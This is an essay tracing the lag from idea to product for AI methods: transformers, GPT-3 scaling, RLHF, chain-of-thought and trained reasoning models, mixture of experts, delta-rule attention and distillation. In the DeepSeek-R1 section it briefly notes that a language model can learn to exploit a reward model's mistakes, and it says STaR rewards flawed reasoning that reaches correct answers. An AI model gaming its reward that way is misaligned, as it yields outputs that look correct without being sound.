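*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, as a transformer with 12 layers. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next word in ordinary text, then adjusted it for particular tasks using labelled examples. The main novelty was the use of a transformer, because other researchers were training recurrent networks in the same way. Each new task still typically needed thousands of labelled examples.

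Google released BERT later that year. GPT represented each word using only that word and the ones before it, so its representation of "banks" in "banks lend money" could not reflect the words "lend money". BERT used the words on both sides, which made it better suited to interpreting text than to writing it.

BERT also gave the transformer an early mass-market use. Abril (2019) reported on October 25, in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*, that Google was adding BERT to English-language searches in the United States. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* estimated that BERT would help with one in ten of those searches. For example, when someone searched for "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", the old system missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil. Some BERT models were too demanding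 for Google's usual hardware, so the company used its TPU chips to serve search results for the first time.

Google Search began using a transformer a little over two years after the design came out. As with speech recognition and translation, Google was improving a service people already used.

### Scaling up to GPT-3

GPT-2 followed in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text. Its new idea was that a single language model could attempt many tasks without further training if the user described the task in the input. The results were often poor. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it got only 4% right.

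In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published evidence that larger models would do better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured the loss L, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With the best choice of model size for each amount of compute C, the loss followed

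L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89. Scale mattered far more than the model's exact shape. At a fixed size, the researchers could vary the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with little effect.

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) traces the finding that performance changes predictably with scale to a 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues. Kaplan's team made the finding precise enough to help plan a very large training run. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such scaling formulas as descriptions of the range researchers have measured, not as universal laws.

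GPT-3 came out in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2's. GPT-3's size made a technique from GPT-2 far more useful. A user could put a few worked examples in the input, such as English words with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern without changing its weights. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64.3% right without examples and 71.2% with them. On Natural Questions it reached about 30%.

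Training compute grew enormously over these three years:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training FLOP | Multiple of the 2017 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | 2017 | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 355 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 23 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2019 | 355 million | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 185 |
| T5-11B | 2019 | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 1,400 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13,700 |

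The first figure comes from multiplying 3.5 days by eight GPUs and by an assumed 9.5 trillion operations per second per GPU. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues counted six operations per parameter for each of 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), or 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Counting the 2017 model's operations the same way gives about 10¹⁹, which would make the increase more than 30,000-fold.

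Available computing power had to grow less than either multiple suggests, because the 2017 transformer was a small project for its time. Training a group of English-to-French models for Google's 2016 translator had already taken about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3 took less than 300 times as much. Part of the 13,700-fold increase therefore came from developers being willing to spend more on a single model.

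### Learning from human preferences

GPT-3 was an awkward product because it continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helped to fix this. Paul Christiano and colleagues had introduced the method in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2020 researchers were using it to train models that summarised text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to a wide range of customers' requests in three steps:

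1. Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 requests and answers.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 requests. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that its answers earned higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by step 1.

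For each pair of answers, the reward model's loss is

−log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is the score of the answer people preferred, r₂ is the score of the other one, and σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of being the better one, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

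The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (each is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

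Most test requests came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which could have favoured the new models, but requests written for GPT-3 gave similar results. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, so the preference for the small model doesn't mean that it knew more. In January 2022, InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's paid service for software developers.

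### ChatGPT as a product

ChatGPT added little to the method. OpenAI (2022) trained it the same way as InstructGPT, with extra examples in which people wrote both sides of a conversation. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), OpenAI's Jan Leike said developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman said ChatGPT's raw abilities differed little from those of earlier models.

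ChatGPT let anyone talk to the model on a free website. OpenAI launched it on November 30, 2022 as a research preview. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Thompson (2022) reports in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that GPT-3 had taken up to two years to reach a million, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million within two months.

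### Whether the transformer was a break

Results on the Penn Treebank, a long-established benchmark for predicting text, improved fairly smoothly from 2014. When the first transformers appeared in late 2017 and 2018, results kept improving at about the same rate. Progress may have been somewhat faster after 2017, but the difference is hard to see in the data.

This could mean that recurrent networks would have continued to improve without the transformer, but Kaplan and colleagues provide some evidence against that. They trained LSTM networks and transformers on the same text, and the LSTMs did as well on words near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. The Penn Treebank also has only about a million words of training text, which is tiny by modern standards, so it is a poor test of a design that makes huge training runs practical.

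A smooth trend can also consist of many separate ideas, each taking over when the previous one stops producing gains. In that case, the trend would not have continued without the transformer, even though the transformer did not speed it up. The idea supposedly still missing for AGI could likewise arrive as one more improvement on the usual curve, and people might recognise its importance only years later.

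### How much of the wait was scaling

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of the five years to scaling up. It argues that a leading AI company willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. The growth in compute between 2017 and 2020 fits this view, but that covers only the 35 months from the transformer to GPT-3. ChatGPT took another 30 months. GPT-3.5 may have needed further scaling, but much of the work in those months went into collecting human feedback and turning the model into a product.

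The small InstructGPT model is stronger evidence that scale was not the only obstacle. Training a GPT-3 model of that size took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than RoBERTa-Large had used in 2019. The reward model had six billion parameters, and a slightly larger GPT-3 model took 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than T5. A large company could therefore have trained a similar system in 2019, two years after the invention of RLHF. It might not have been popular, since a model can beat an untuned GPT-3 without being a good chatbot, but the attempt did not have to wait for bigger computers. Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries has a separate entry for RLHF and chatbots in 2022, which fits this reading better than it fits his explanation of the delay.

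Brown and colleagues recognised in 2020 that scaling up text prediction alone would probably reach a limit. They suggested reinforcement learning and learning from people as ways to get past it. Both ideas were already in print, and the remaining work was to apply them to a general language model.

Scaling up also involved research. In 2017 nobody had shown that thousands of times more compute would be worth paying for, and detailed evidence came only with a study in 2020. A new paradigm would need similar experiments, because a formula fitted to transformers may not apply to it. Those experiments should go faster now, since the largest model in the 2020 study would be small today.

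| Method | Idea | Demonstration | First product | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017, on translation | by 2019, in Google Search | 2019, in Google Search |
| GPT models | 2018 | 2020, on trivia questions | by 2021, in OpenAI's developer service | 2022 to 2023, in ChatGPT |
| RLHF | 2017 | by 2022, on customers' requests | by 2022, in OpenAI's developer service | 2022 to 2023, in ChatGPT |

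The transformer took two years to reach mass use if the end point is Google Search and five if it is ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the closer comparison for AGI because it had to handle almost any written request, while Search needed only to interpret short queries better. However, the last ten months or so of the five years are little evidence of when AGI could exist, because developers could already use much the same models. Excluding those months, it took about four and a half years to get a general language model that followed instructions.

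## From chain-of-thought prompting to trained reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released an early one in September 2024, less than three years after Google researchers made the underlying idea widely known. If the idea missing for AGI could become a product that fast, the long past delays would matter much less. But reasoning models were built on existing language models, and an idea that can't build on them could take longer.

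### One problem, with and without steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a language model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The same model was given the question twice, each time after a solved problem about tennis balls. When the solved problem showed only the answer, the model answered 27, which is wrong. When it also showed the working, the model wrote out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. Including the working is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it is a variation on the examples that GPT-3's users were already putting in their inputs.

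Writing out the steps helps partly because a transformer does a limited amount of calculation before it produces each word. A model that writes out its working can spread the calculation over many words and use attention to look back at earlier results. Each step is also easier than the whole problem. *NN Inner Monologue* points out that errors multiply, so a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but at 99% per step it will solve 95%.

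Extra computation alone is not enough to improve a model's answers. In the January 2022 version of their paper, Wei and colleagues tested a 137-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps. The model solved 6.3% of the problems with ordinary prompting and 14.8% when it wrote out the steps before answering. It solved 6.0% when it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, and 5.9% when it gave the answer before its reasoning.

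The final version of the paper covered more models, and Wei and colleagues found that the benefit depended heavily on size:

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

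With chain-of-thought prompting, small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did slightly worse than when they answered directly. Anyone who tried the technique on a language model from 2018 would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers had been training networks on worked solutions since at least 2017. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written explanations. Standard translation-style networks did no better than chance on them. A network that generated the explanation step by step, with built-in operations for the arithmetic, was twice as accurate. This approach needed many human-written explanations, which were expensive to collect.

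GPT-3 made step-by-step explanations easy to obtain. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found in July 2020 that the model could do arithmetic it usually got wrong if a character in the story worked through it step by step. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early user describes adding up a list of numbers with two copies of the model, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep the running total. The model struggled with large sums, and the user almost gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked.

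*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea more systematically by letting models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". On a set of polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% when models had only a few examples in the prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% when they were trained further.

In his notes on *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak says a released model turned out, a year and a half later, to be much more capable than people had thought. But the table above overstates how much ability was going unused, because its GPT-3 figures come from later versions that were probably tuned to follow instructions, like InstructGPT. In the January 2022 tests, the original GPT-3 did about as well as Google's 137-billion-parameter model, which solved only 14.8% of the problems even with steps. Earlier publicity would have given researchers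 a head start, but not a system that could do school mathematics reliably.

### Training on the model's own solutions

A prompt can only bring out what a model is already able to do. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, published a way to train the ability in March 2022, two months after the first chain-of-thought paper. It repeats a short loop:

1. The model writes out reasoning and an answer for each problem in a large set.
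2. The software keeps the solutions whose final answer is correct.
3. For problems the model got wrong, the software reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
4. The original model trains on all the successful solutions, and the improved version starts the next round.

Nobody has to write or check the reasoning, apart from a few examples at the start. Zelikman and colleagues showed that the loop is approximately reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It raised the share of GSM8K problems that a six-billion-parameter model solved from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% when the same model was trained to give answers without reasoning.

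The loop can't start unless the model already gets some answers right, and GPT-2 was too weak to do so even on simple addition. The loop also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which is common on multiple-choice tests. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tried to fix this by training a reward model on people's grades for each step of a solution, so that a solution with bad steps would score lower even if its answer was right.

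### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek went back to checking only the final answer. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, but describes the training in much more detail than OpenAI did. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because a language model can learn to exploit their mistakes, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. Instead, a simple program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.

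Training began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model the company already had. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer with reward r then received an "advantage":

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, but limits how far the model can change at once.

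If all 16 answers are wrong, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 15% chance of solving a problem will get at least one of 16 attempts right 93% of the time, while a model with a 0.1% chance will do so less than 2% of the time. This explains why the same method can fail on one generation of models and work very well on a later one.

During 10,400 training steps, the model produced about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's solutions became longer during training, and it began to check its work, although nobody had given it examples of this. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both the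 score and the typical length jumped.

The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training, including some on writing and general questions.

### o1 and the effect of thinking time

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, but gave few details. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, averaged 12% on a set of AIME problems. On the same problems, the full o1 got 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

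Accuracy also rose steadily as o1 spent more time on each problem. OpenAI plotted accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. On such a chart, a straight line means that each gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy in a similar way.

ChatGPT users got o1-preview that day, which scored 45%, rather than the full o1. The preview was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics, coding and data analysis, but people did not prefer it for some writing tasks.

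Other companies soon followed. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list on the subject, includes 2025 "thinking" models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. By then, trained reasoning was a standard part of leading companies' models.

On the day of o1's release, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the model thought for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. *o1* (2024) quotes him asking what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A proof produced with AI arrived in November 2026, 26 months after o1's release.

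The method is still changing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a September report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual sequence of steps. Written chains of thought may therefore be only one stage in the development of reasoning models.

### A refinement or a new paradigm

| Method | Idea | Demonstration | First product | Mass use |
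|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2020 (2017 for training on worked solutions) | 2022, on school mathematics | unclear | unclear |
| Trained reasoning models | 2022 | 2024, on competition mathematics | 2024, in ChatGPT | 2025, in leading companies' models |

Trained reasoning took two and a half years to get from STaR to a product. The lag is about four years if counted from the AI Dungeon players and more than seven if counted from the algebra explanations of 2017. The demonstration and the product have the same date because OpenAI announced them together, but its researchers must have seen good results earlier.

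Whether this is a fair precedent for AGI depends on how much existing work the method could reuse. A refinement improves how people train or use an existing design, so it can build on existing models. A new paradigm replaces the design, so its developers may have to start again with small experiments, new software and perhaps different chips.

By this standard, reasoning models are a refinement. R1 was a transformer that could solve some competition problems before its reinforcement learning began, and its training algorithm was a simplified version of the one used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI released o1-preview directly in a chatbot that millions of people already used. Even the combination of search and reinforcement learning had precedents. In van Doorn's forum thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), Jason Rute wrote that o1's approach was very reminiscent of what already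 worked in formal theorem proving, where software checks every step of a proof.

There is a good case for the opposite view. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, stressed that o1 could make up for less training by thinking for longer. This gave developers a second way to turn compute into better answers, and OpenAI said the limits of this approach differed substantially from those of ordinary training. Reinforcement learning also let a model find solutions that were not in any human text. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote that the largest models struggled with multi-step problems and that making them bigger hardly helped, so a sceptic could reasonably have said then that AI needed a new idea to do mathematics. That idea turned out to be simple, and it reached the public in under three years.

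Some early results suggested that the change was narrower than this. ARC Prize, which runs a test of unfamiliar puzzles, found that o1 did only modestly on it despite excelling in mathematics and programming contests. Answers in those contests are easy to check, which this kind of training requires. Later progress in mathematics doesn't show whether the method works as well where nobody can write a program to check the answer.

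Even if reasoning models are a refinement, the case is still a problem for the argument from past delays. A sceptic needs a reason to think that whatever today's models lack can't be added to them, and can't just assume that fixing it will take decades. If it can't be added, two and a half years is a poor guide to how long the fix will take, because most of the work behind o1 had gone into its underlying language model.

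## Decades-old ideas now used in leading models

Some techniques in today's leading models come from papers more than thirty years old. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, sends each word to a few specialised parts of its network, an approach from 1991. It also updates its memory with a rule from 1960. The idea supposedly missing for AGI may likewise already be in print, but that would shorten the wait only if old papers help people find such ideas.

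### Mixture of experts

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of ordinary units that processes every word separately. These blocks hold most of the model's parameters, and in a standard transformer all of them work on every word. A mixture of experts replaces the block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each word. The output is

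y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Suppose the router scores four experts at 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the best two. The softmax function turns their scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two weights are zero, so the computer can skip half of the work.

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the formula in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They wanted to stop different parts of a task from interfering with each other inside one network. They tested the method on telling apart four vowels spoken by 75 people. A mixture of four or eight very simple experts learned in about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network, but was no more accurate. Every expert ran on every input, so the mixture skipped no computation.

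*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google, turned the method into a way to save computation. Running only a few experts causes two problems. Experts that do well early get more words to learn from, so they improve further while the rest never learn. The experts also sit on different chips, which work inefficiently if each expert gets only a handful of words at a time. Shazeer's team added noise to the router's scores, penalised uneven use, and pooled words from many chips into large batches. Their models had up to 137 billion parameters, over 600 times as many as the large transformer of the same year. The idea was the same as in the 1991 paper, which the 2017 paper cited, and Hinton co-wrote both.

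DeepSeek later made the experts smaller. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), this lets the router combine knowledge more finely with the same amount of computation. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 of 64 experts, each a quarter of the size, allows more than four billion. DeepSeek also kept some experts running for every word to hold common knowledge, though Alibaba's Qwen3 left these out.

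The method reached a paid service by 2023 with Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI. DeepSeek-V3 then took it to a mass audience through the chatbot that became popular in early 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe larger models that use an even smaller share of their parameters:

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per word | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
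| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Kimi K3 routes each word to 16 of its 896 experts, or 1.8%. The share of active parameters is higher because attention and two shared experts run for every word.

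*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, estimates that mixture of experts made training about twice as efficient, or perhaps three times as efficient with DeepSeek's refinements. That gain is small compared with the growth in training compute between the 2017 transformer and GPT-3.

### The delta rule and fast weights

Ordinary attention gets expensive in long texts, partly because it has to keep a key and a value for every earlier word. Linear attention drops the softmax function, which makes it possible to add all the keys and values into one table S of fixed size:

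Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

Here k and v are the key and value of the new word, and vkᵀ is the grid made by multiplying every entry of v by every entry of k. The network looks something up by multiplying S by a query.

Simple addition causes trouble when information changes. Suppose a text gives the price of a ticket as 5 and later corrects it to 8, and both facts have the key (1, 0). The table then returns 13. The delta rule looks up the stored value first and adds only a correction:

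Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

With β = 1, the correction is 8 − 5 = 3, so the table returns 8. With β = 0.5, it returns 6.5. The delta rule also helps when keys overlap. In an example from *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) with three yes-or-no facts, plain linear attention gets two wrong and the delta rule gets one wrong.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the delta rule in 1960 as a way to train a single layer of units. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described fast weights, in which one network learns to rewrite the weights of another while they process a sequence. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that Schmidhuber's fast-weight equations match those of linear attention, apart from normalisation. They then replaced the additive weight update with the delta rule, creating a design now called DeltaNet.

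DeltaNet was slow to train. Each correction depends on what the table already holds, so the software had to process text one token at a time. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) solved this by cutting the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, and calculating each chunk's effect with a few large matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs. With 64-token chunks, a text of 8,192 tokens takes 128 consecutive steps instead of 8,192. The method relies on another old result, a compact formula from the 1980s for products of matrices. A DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters outperformed other recent designs with a fixed-size memory, and versions that kept some ordinary attention outperformed strong transformers.

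DeltaNet also could not clear its memory quickly when the subject changed. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) added a gate that can shrink the whole table at once, much like the gate in an LSTM. In one test, models had to find a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text. The gated version succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% for DeltaNet. With twice as much text, the gated version's success rate fell to 29.6%.

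Some production models mix delta-rule layers with other kinds of attention. Kimi's model card lists 69 delta-rule layers out of 93 in K3, and SemiAnalysis (2026) traces their design back through Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet to linear attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the November update, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69 and changed the other 24. His *LLM Architecture Gallery* shows 48 such layers out of 64 in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Other models use different methods. MiniMax-M2 went back from linear to full attention, according to jianyuh's *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025). DeepSeek-V4 handles long texts by compressing the stored keys and values.

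The old papers influenced only part of this work. Schlag's group knew both the delta rule and fast weights and deliberately built on them. But Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues had arrived at linear attention in 2020 by looking for a more efficient transformer. A year later, Schlag's group pointed out that linear attention matched the 1990s fast-weight equations.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". These outputs contain more information than plain labels. If a teacher scores a photograph at 8 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "car", the softmax function gives "cat" a probability of 98%, which adds little to the label. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 4 before applying softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student also learns that the cat looks more like a dog than a car.

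Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced the method for shrinking models now called distillation in *Model Compression* (2006). They used large collections of models to label artificial examples, then trained one small neural network on those labels. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean added a temperature setting that softens the larger model's output probabilities, and credited Caruana's group in the abstract. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained on labels alone and 74 when it also learned from a larger network, which made 67. In speech recognition, one distilled network did almost as well as the ten networks it learned from.

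The nine years between those papers were probably due to a lack of demand, since no technical obstacle explains the gap and few products before 2012 depended on neural networks too large for their hardware. By 2017, Google was using distillation for the voice of its Assistant, because the original speech model was too slow for live conversation.

Distillation is now a routine part of building language models. DeepSeek used R1's solutions to train a model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same model scored only 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead. For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them as teachers for one model. That model's loss is high when it gives a high probability to words that have a low probability under its teachers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress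 (v2)* suggests that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year.

Schmidhuber traces distillation to his own work in 1991, when he trained one recurrent network to imitate another. He wanted to combine a two-level system into a single network that could remember further back. Distillation also trains one network on another's outputs, but its purpose is to make a copy of a large model that takes less compute to run. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) built on "Model Compression" (2006).

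### Schmidhuber's case for early credit

akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, lays out how Schmidhuber connects work from 1991 to modern AI. In this account, fast weights led to the transformer, and one network's imitation of another led to the distillation behind DeepSeek-R1. Sepp Hochreiter's student thesis led to LSTM and then to ResNet, a very deep image network from 2015. Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, gives a timeline for the last of these, which matters to him partly because the ResNet paper is the most cited scientific article of the century.

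He has a reasonable case. Anyone can check the publication dates, the equations for linear attention do match, and by the usual rules of science the first person to publish an idea deserves credit even if later researchers never read the work.

Yann LeCun replied that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. A more specific objection is that fast weights match linear attention, but the 2017 transformer used the softmax function. Yang and colleagues report that plain linear attention is much worse than a transformer at modelling language, so the difference matters. Schlag and colleagues themselves also list memories built from the same kind of grid as far back as 1961. They set these apart because the earlier systems followed fixed rules, while Schmidhuber's 1991 networks learned what to store. If that difference is enough to treat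 the 1991 networks as a separate idea, the softmax function may be enough to do the same for the transformer.

The dispute affects how long the delays appear. Dating the transformer from the 1991 work on fast weights instead of from 2017 adds 26 years to its history, but no one was trying to develop fast weights into a chatbot during that time.

### Capsule networks

Hinton worked on all three of the revived ideas, and he also promoted capsule networks, which have not succeeded so far. A convolutional network can detect the parts of an object but keeps little information about how they fit together, so it may still classify an image as a face when the mouth and an eye are swapped. A capsule is a group of units that describes one part, including its position, size and angle. Each capsule predicts the position and angle of the larger object it might belong to, and the network strengthens the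 connections between capsules whose predictions agree.

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton presented a working version of capsules in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). Their network misread 0.25% of handwritten digits, similar to the rate for much deeper networks. On pairs of overlapping digits, its error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. But on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, even seven capsule networks combined got 10.6% wrong, which was no better than early convolutional networks. Capsules also ran badly on existing chips. Nine years later, neither DeepSeek-V4 nor Kimi K3 uses them.

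Capsules looked more promising in their first tests than mixture of experts had in 1991, so anyone choosing between neglected ideas by their early results would have picked the wrong one. Capsules may still return, since a critic in 2010 could have called mixture of experts a failure too.

### If the missing idea is already in print

| Method | Idea | Demonstration | First product | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
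| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017, on language modelling and translation | by 2023, in Mixtral | by 2025, in DeepSeek's chatbot |
| Delta rule in linear attention | 2021 (1960 and early 1990s for its parts) | 2024, on language modelling | by 2025, in Qwen3-Next | unclear |
| Distillation | 2006 | 2015, on speech recognition | by 2017, in Google Assistant | by 2017, in Google Assistant |

If somebody has already published the idea that AGI needs, the remaining discovery time is how long researchers take to recognise it. The 26 years between the first two dates for mixture of experts are a poor estimate of that time, because Hinton knew about the method throughout and it became valuable only when researchers wanted networks too large to run in full. DeltaNet suggests that the wait can be short once the rest of the technology is ready, since it reached a released model about a year after Yang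 and colleagues found a way to train it efficiently.

An old paper may also make no difference. Katharopoulos and colleagues did not need the earlier work on fast weights to arrive at linear attention, because transformers had given researchers an obvious reason to look for a form of attention that needed less computation. If the missing idea becomes equally obvious, researchers will find it whether or not it has already been published.

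All three revivals mainly made models cheaper to train or run. Kimi (2026) reports an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times from K2 to K3, which includes the combined effects of sparser experts, delta-rule layers and better training data. People who believe that an idea is missing usually mean one that would give models an ability they lack today, such as learning well from few examples. Backpropagation is a closer precedent for that kind of idea because it allowed networks to learn features that nobody had programmed. It too was in print for years before most neural network researchers knew of it.

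## Whether hardware and data set the pace

The neural translators of 1997 had a sound design but lacked fast computers and enough text. Cases like this have led some researchers to argue that hardware sets the pace of AI, and others to argue that data does. If either group is right, the average length of past delays matters less for AGI than whether the missing idea will suit existing chips and data.

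### The hardware lottery

An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) introduced the term in *The Hardware Lottery*, using deep neural networks as the main example. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but researchers did not widely accept deep networks until decades later. Hooker blames much of that gap on unsuitable chips.

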